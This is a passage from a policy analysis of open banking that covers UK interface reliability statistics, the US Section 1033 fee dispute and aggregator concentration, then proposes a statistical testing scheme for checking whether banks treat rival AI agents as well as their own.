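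The banks still pay for monitoring of performance and availability, as the CMA requires. There is no permanent supervisor yet. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services* (2026), a Treasury minister said in April that the government would consult on giving the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) powers over open banking and a successor to Open Banking Limited.

Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Impact Report* (2025) reports that 1 in 17 consumers and businesses used open banking in March 2021, and 1 in 5 in March 2025. Open Banking Limited counted 18.81 million user connections by June 2026, up from 15.16 million in July 2025. A person who connects accounts at two banks is counted twice, so the number of people is lower.

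### Eight years of reliability figures

The first performance figures from the central body, then called the Open Banking Implementation Entity, covered August 2018. Average availability that month was 98.11%, equivalent to about 14 hours of downtime. Open Banking Limited reported 99.70% in February 2024, and its *API Performance Stats* lists 99.51% for September 2026, or about three and a half hours of downtime.

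Responses also got faster. *Open Banking API performance review 2020* (2020), by Yapily, a company that connects apps to banks, reported an average response time of 1,154 milliseconds in February 2020. The official average was 374 milliseconds in February 2024 and 327 in September 2026. Yapily looked at a different set of banks, so the size of the improvement is approximate.

In Open Banking's early years, people disagreed about whether it was working. Growth Street, a business lender, calculated from public data that the system had been available only 83% of the time in the first quarter of 2019, according to MoneyAge's *Open Banking outages criticised*. The central body replied that average availability had never been below 96.97%. Finextra's *Is Open Banking being hobbled by outages?* gives the lender's total as 5,000 hours of downtime, but it also reports 159 outages lasting six weeks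 on average, which would be about 160,000 hours. At least one of these figures must measure something else, perhaps the time until a bank closed its fault report. A regulator should define what counts as downtime before it collects any data.

Outside testers could check the banks' performance without relying on the banks' own reports. Finextra reported that one tester, APImetrics, found that three of the largest banks fell below adequate quality throughout 2018, and that the weaker banks got worse when they released new versions. Another tester, APIContext, made about eight million test calls to 29 UK banks between June 2023 and July 2024 and found that performance had improved overall but still fell short (Finextra).

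A bank could do well on average while the function that a rival most needs works badly. In September 2026, AIB Group (UK) took 52 milliseconds to return a balance but 2,238 to handle a variable recurring payment, which a third party can make repeatedly within limits the customer has approved. Bank of Ireland UK's balances were available 99% of the time, weighted by traffic, but its lists of saved payees only 85%.

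The official tables also can't show whether warning screens are driving customers away, because the count of failed calls leaves out consents that customers abandon. Only HSBC includes abandoned consents in its rejected calls, which makes it look worse than banks that report less.

### Section 1033 and JPMorgan's fees

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US banking law, gives consumers a right to electronic information about their accounts. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) adopted rules to implement it, which generally banned banks from charging for the required access. According to Mondaq's *Open Banking Regulation In 2026* (2026), the rules have not been repealed, but a federal court in Kentucky has barred the CFPB from enforcing them. The appeal is on hold while the CFPB rewrites the rules.

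JPMorgan meanwhile proposed charging bank-data aggregators such as Plaid for customers' data (Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Seeks Comments on Bank Fees as Consumer-Data Rule Reworked* (2025)). Aggregators and financial technology companies lobbied against the fees, and Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* (2025) suggests that this helped persuade the CFPB to ask for a pause in the lawsuit on 29 July 2025 and promise a new rule. JPMorgan and Plaid renewed their contract that September and kept the details of its pricing structure private.

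The CFPB had hoped to finish the new rule by the end of 2025, according to American Banker's *CFPB revamps 1033 open banking rule with new focus on fees*. In August 2026 it sent a proposal to the White House for review, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Says Data Aggregators Should Pay Fees* reported its new position on price. On 1 September, *What Nonbank Lenders Should Watch In 'Open Banking' Redo* (Ward, 2026) still called the rewrite "forthcoming". *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) reports that experts expect either the banks or the financial technology companies to sue, depending on the fee terms.

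Banks can fairly argue that secure interfaces cost money, but, as with WhatsApp, only rivals would really pay a fee for access. At a hypothetical one cent per request, a budgeting app that refreshes a balance four times a day would owe $14.60 a year for each user. A fee based on audited costs would let banks recover their expenses without letting them set any price they liked.

The UK avoided this dispute at first because the nine banks provide the required functions free, but it has returned with newer functions. UK Payments Initiative, an industry company, is developing a central access fee for commercial variable recurring payments, which the free mandate doesn't cover. The FCA and the payments regulator have said that they won't prioritise a competition investigation into the fee at this stage (FCA's *Regulators give clarity in relation to open banking pricing models*). A single fee saves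 firms from bargaining with every bank but raises the same concern about price as Aduna.

There is much less evidence about quality in the United States. The 2024 rule would have required banks' interfaces to answer at least 99.5% of requests properly each month and the banks to publish the result. The CFPB can't enforce the rule, so there is no official American record to compare with the British one.

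### Aggregators as the new gatekeepers

In 2021 the aggregator TrueLayer told the CMA that it routed over half of all UK open banking traffic (TrueLayer, 2021). That share alone is enough to make a market highly concentrated by the American measure. The mandate had weakened the banks' control over access, but within about three years most traffic ran through one intermediary.

TrueLayer's position was probably weaker than its share suggests. A regulated app that stopped using it could connect to the nine banks directly, using the same standard and without a contract. An American app that leaves Plaid has to find another aggregator with a JPMorgan contract or negotiate one itself. Aggregators are therefore most dangerous where access depends on private deals. Fees make this worse, because a large aggregator can negotiate a lower price than a small one can.

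Aggregators don't always act in the customer's interest either. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA AELP Comment on PFDR Reconsideration Docket No. CFPB 2025 0037* (2025) quotes the 2024 rule as acknowledging that banks may withhold data to protect their market position and that third parties may collect too much of it. TrueLayer asked the CMA to stop banks from choosing which firms could buy optional functions, and an aggregator with half the traffic should likewise have to treat its own customers equally.

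### Testing for equal treatment

The FCA already makes banks publish the availability and response times of their open banking interfaces. Turkish Bank UK's *Availability and Performance Statistics* reports them every quarter. Revolut publishes the figures for outside firms alongside those for its own app. This is the right comparison, but Revolut counts a minute as "up" if fewer than 5% of requests return a technical error, so an interface that failed 4% of requests all day would score 100%.

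A regulator could extend the comparison to agents as follows:

1. **Record a baseline before the order takes effect.** It should cover prices, limits, terms and the success rates of the platform's own agent and the rival's. Otherwise a platform could let its ordinary website get worse and then present the new interface as an improvement.
2. **Write matched tasks.** Both agents get the same instructions, on similar accounts, and the tester decides in advance what counts as success.
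3. **Run them under the same conditions.** The tester should alternate the agents and use accounts that the platform can't recognise as tests.
4. **Publish success rate, delay, price and refusals** for each function. The refusal reports in Warner's AI AGENT Act draft would supply the last of these.
5. **Appoint an independent tester.** The regulator should choose it, and the platforms should pay through a levy they can't withdraw. It should have no part in building the interface, given what happened with the British trustee.

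### A worked example

Suppose a bank must admit outside agents. Its own agent completes 95% of tasks, and the regulator wants to know whether a rival's completes only 85%. By convention, the tester accepts a 5% risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist and wants an 80% chance, called the power of the test, of detecting one that does. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p is their average, each agent needs about this many tasks:

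n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

With 0.95 and 0.85, n comes to about 140. The number rises steeply as the gap narrows, because the square of the gap is on the bottom of the formula:

| Own agent | Rival's agent | Tasks per agent | Time at five minutes a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 140 | 12 hours |
| 95% | 90% | 435 | 36 hours |
| 95% | 93% | 2,210 | 8 days |
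| 95% | 94% | 8,160 | 28 days |

The regulator should therefore first decide the smallest gap worth acting on. Giving both agents the same tasks can reduce the number of tests needed. If the rival fails every task that the bank's agent fails, plus some others, about 80 pairs are enough to detect the ten-point gap.

If the bank's agent completes 133 of its 140 tasks and the rival's completes 119, the measured gap is ten points, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 17. A regulator that ran this test every month would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Repeating the test to confirm each alarm would cut that to about 3%, but it would also miss more real gaps, since the chance of detecting a ten-point gap both times is only 64%.

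### Why a gap doesn't prove intent

The rival's agent may simply be worse. For example, it may misread the bank's menus or run on a slower model. The location of a third party's servers also affects how fast a bank's interface responds, according to This Week in Fintech.

Records of who caused each failure help only a little, because the bank's own system returns the error code and unclear documentation can lead a competent developer to send a bad request. In September 2026, banks classed about 84% of failed British calls as "business" failures, which include badly formed requests from the third party.

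Testing the rival at other banks is more informative. If it completes 94% of the same tasks at four other banks and 85% at this one, its own skill probably isn't the main cause. If it completes 85% everywhere, the bank probably isn't to blame. The tester can also compare how much each agent's success rate has changed since the baseline. Detecting a ten-point change takes about 210 tasks per agent in each period.

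Even if the bank caused the gap, it may have done so through neglect rather than intent. Internal documents might show which, but a regulator can avoid the question by requiring equal results. Once the tester had ruled out the rival's own faults, the bank would have to explain the gap or close it, and intent would affect only the size of a fine.

### From reading accounts to acting on them

Most of this experience is with firms that read data, but the UK also has some with firms that move money. In July 2021 the CMA made variable recurring payments compulsory for "sweeping", which means moving money between a customer's own accounts (CMA's *Retail banking market investigation*). The nine banks handled 7.73 million of these payments in June 2026. An outside firm in Britain can therefore already do much of what JPMorgan's Smart Cash does, within limits the customer sets. Common standards and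 separate figures for each function should work just as well for agents.

Success will be harder to measure for agents than for open banking, where a call succeeds if the bank returns the right data or accepts the payment. An agent can pay the wrong person even if every call succeeds, so the tester has to check whether the user got what they asked for. The tester also has to count harmful mistakes separately from harmless failures, because sending a user's rent to a stranger is much worse than making them start a task again.

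Extra screens are also easier to justify when money is moving, so it is useful to compare them with what the bank asks of customers who use its own agent.

A baseline will also go out of date quickly. Banks change their interfaces a few times a year, but an agent provider can replace the model behind its agent overnight, which will change the success rate even if the bank has done nothing. The tester could run one unchanging reference agent alongside the others, so that a fall in its results would suggest that the platform was the cause.

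In the United States, it isn't certain that agents will have a right to access consumers' bank data. The CFPB has asked who counts as a "representative" able to request a consumer's data, according to Orrick's *The CFPB's PFDR Rule Revisited* (2025). If the new definition is narrow, a bank could exclude Muse without making its interface any worse.
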